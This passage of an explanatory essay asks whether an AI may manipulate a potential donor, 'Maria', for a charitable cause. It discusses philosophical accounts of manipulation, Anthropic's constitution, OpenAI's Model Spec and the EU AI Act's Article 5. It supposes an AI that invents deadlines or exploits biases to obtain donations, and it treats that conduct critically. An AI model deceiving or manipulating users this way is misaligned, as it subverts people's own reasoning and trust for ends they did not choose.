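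The Maria who disagrees has no such decision for the AI to support. Facts and planning are also least likely to work on her, so the AI has the most to gain by exploiting her biases. Massimo Renzo describes manipulation as turning someone's ability to act on reasons against her to serve the manipulator's ends, which is exactly what the AI would be doing to Maria. A utilitarian may not care about her dignity as such, and *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (Baron, 2016) proposes changing Sunstein's definition of manipulation to fit a utilitarian view. But even an AI that counted only welfare would have to weigh the extra £50 against the risks of being found out and of being wrong. It would have a reason to deceive her only if the stakes were high, the deception would stay secret and its judgment was very reliable, and only the AI would judge whether these conditions were met.

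### Rules for current systems

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids most of this, even for a good cause. Claude may influence what people believe and do only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also says that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would not be comfortable telling her how it is influencing her, or if it expects that she would be upset to find out. Part of Anthropic's reasoning is that Claude talks to so many people that it could influence society far more than any individual could.

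By this standard, the AI may give Maria the facts, the comparison and the pledge, but it may not invent a deadline. It could show her a photograph of a typical patient to help her understand what the programme does, but not because it had found that her judgment was weakest when she saw such photographs. The standard covers Claude's own attempts to influence people. Separate rules about harm determine whether it may help a charity write a manipulative appeal.

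The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus on whose purpose the influence serves. They forbid an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. An assistant that decided for itself to raise money for strangers would have such an agenda, however benevolent. It could answer Maria's questions about the programme but not choose its answers to get her to pay.

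The law is narrower. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques meet three conditions. They must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. Present bias and scope insensitivity do not count as such vulnerabilities, since nearly everyone has them.

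Because of the harm condition, the ban does not cover much well-meant manipulation. If the AI lies about a deadline to get Maria to give £50 that she can easily spare, and the money saves a life, it is hard to identify any significant harm. But good intentions are not a defence, because the ban applies to techniques that have a distorting effect as well as to those that aim at one, and nothing in the article allows the good done to strangers to cancel out the harm to the person deceived. An AI that manipulated someone into giving away her savings could break the law however many lives the money saved. The Act's preamble also mentions harms that build up over time, so £50 a month might eventually count as significant harm if Maria was poor, or if her sister lost her flat as a result.

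Other laws may fill part of the gap. EU consumer law forbids traders from falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, even if no one suffers significant harm. But it applies to businesses that sell goods and services, so it may not cover a request for a donation.
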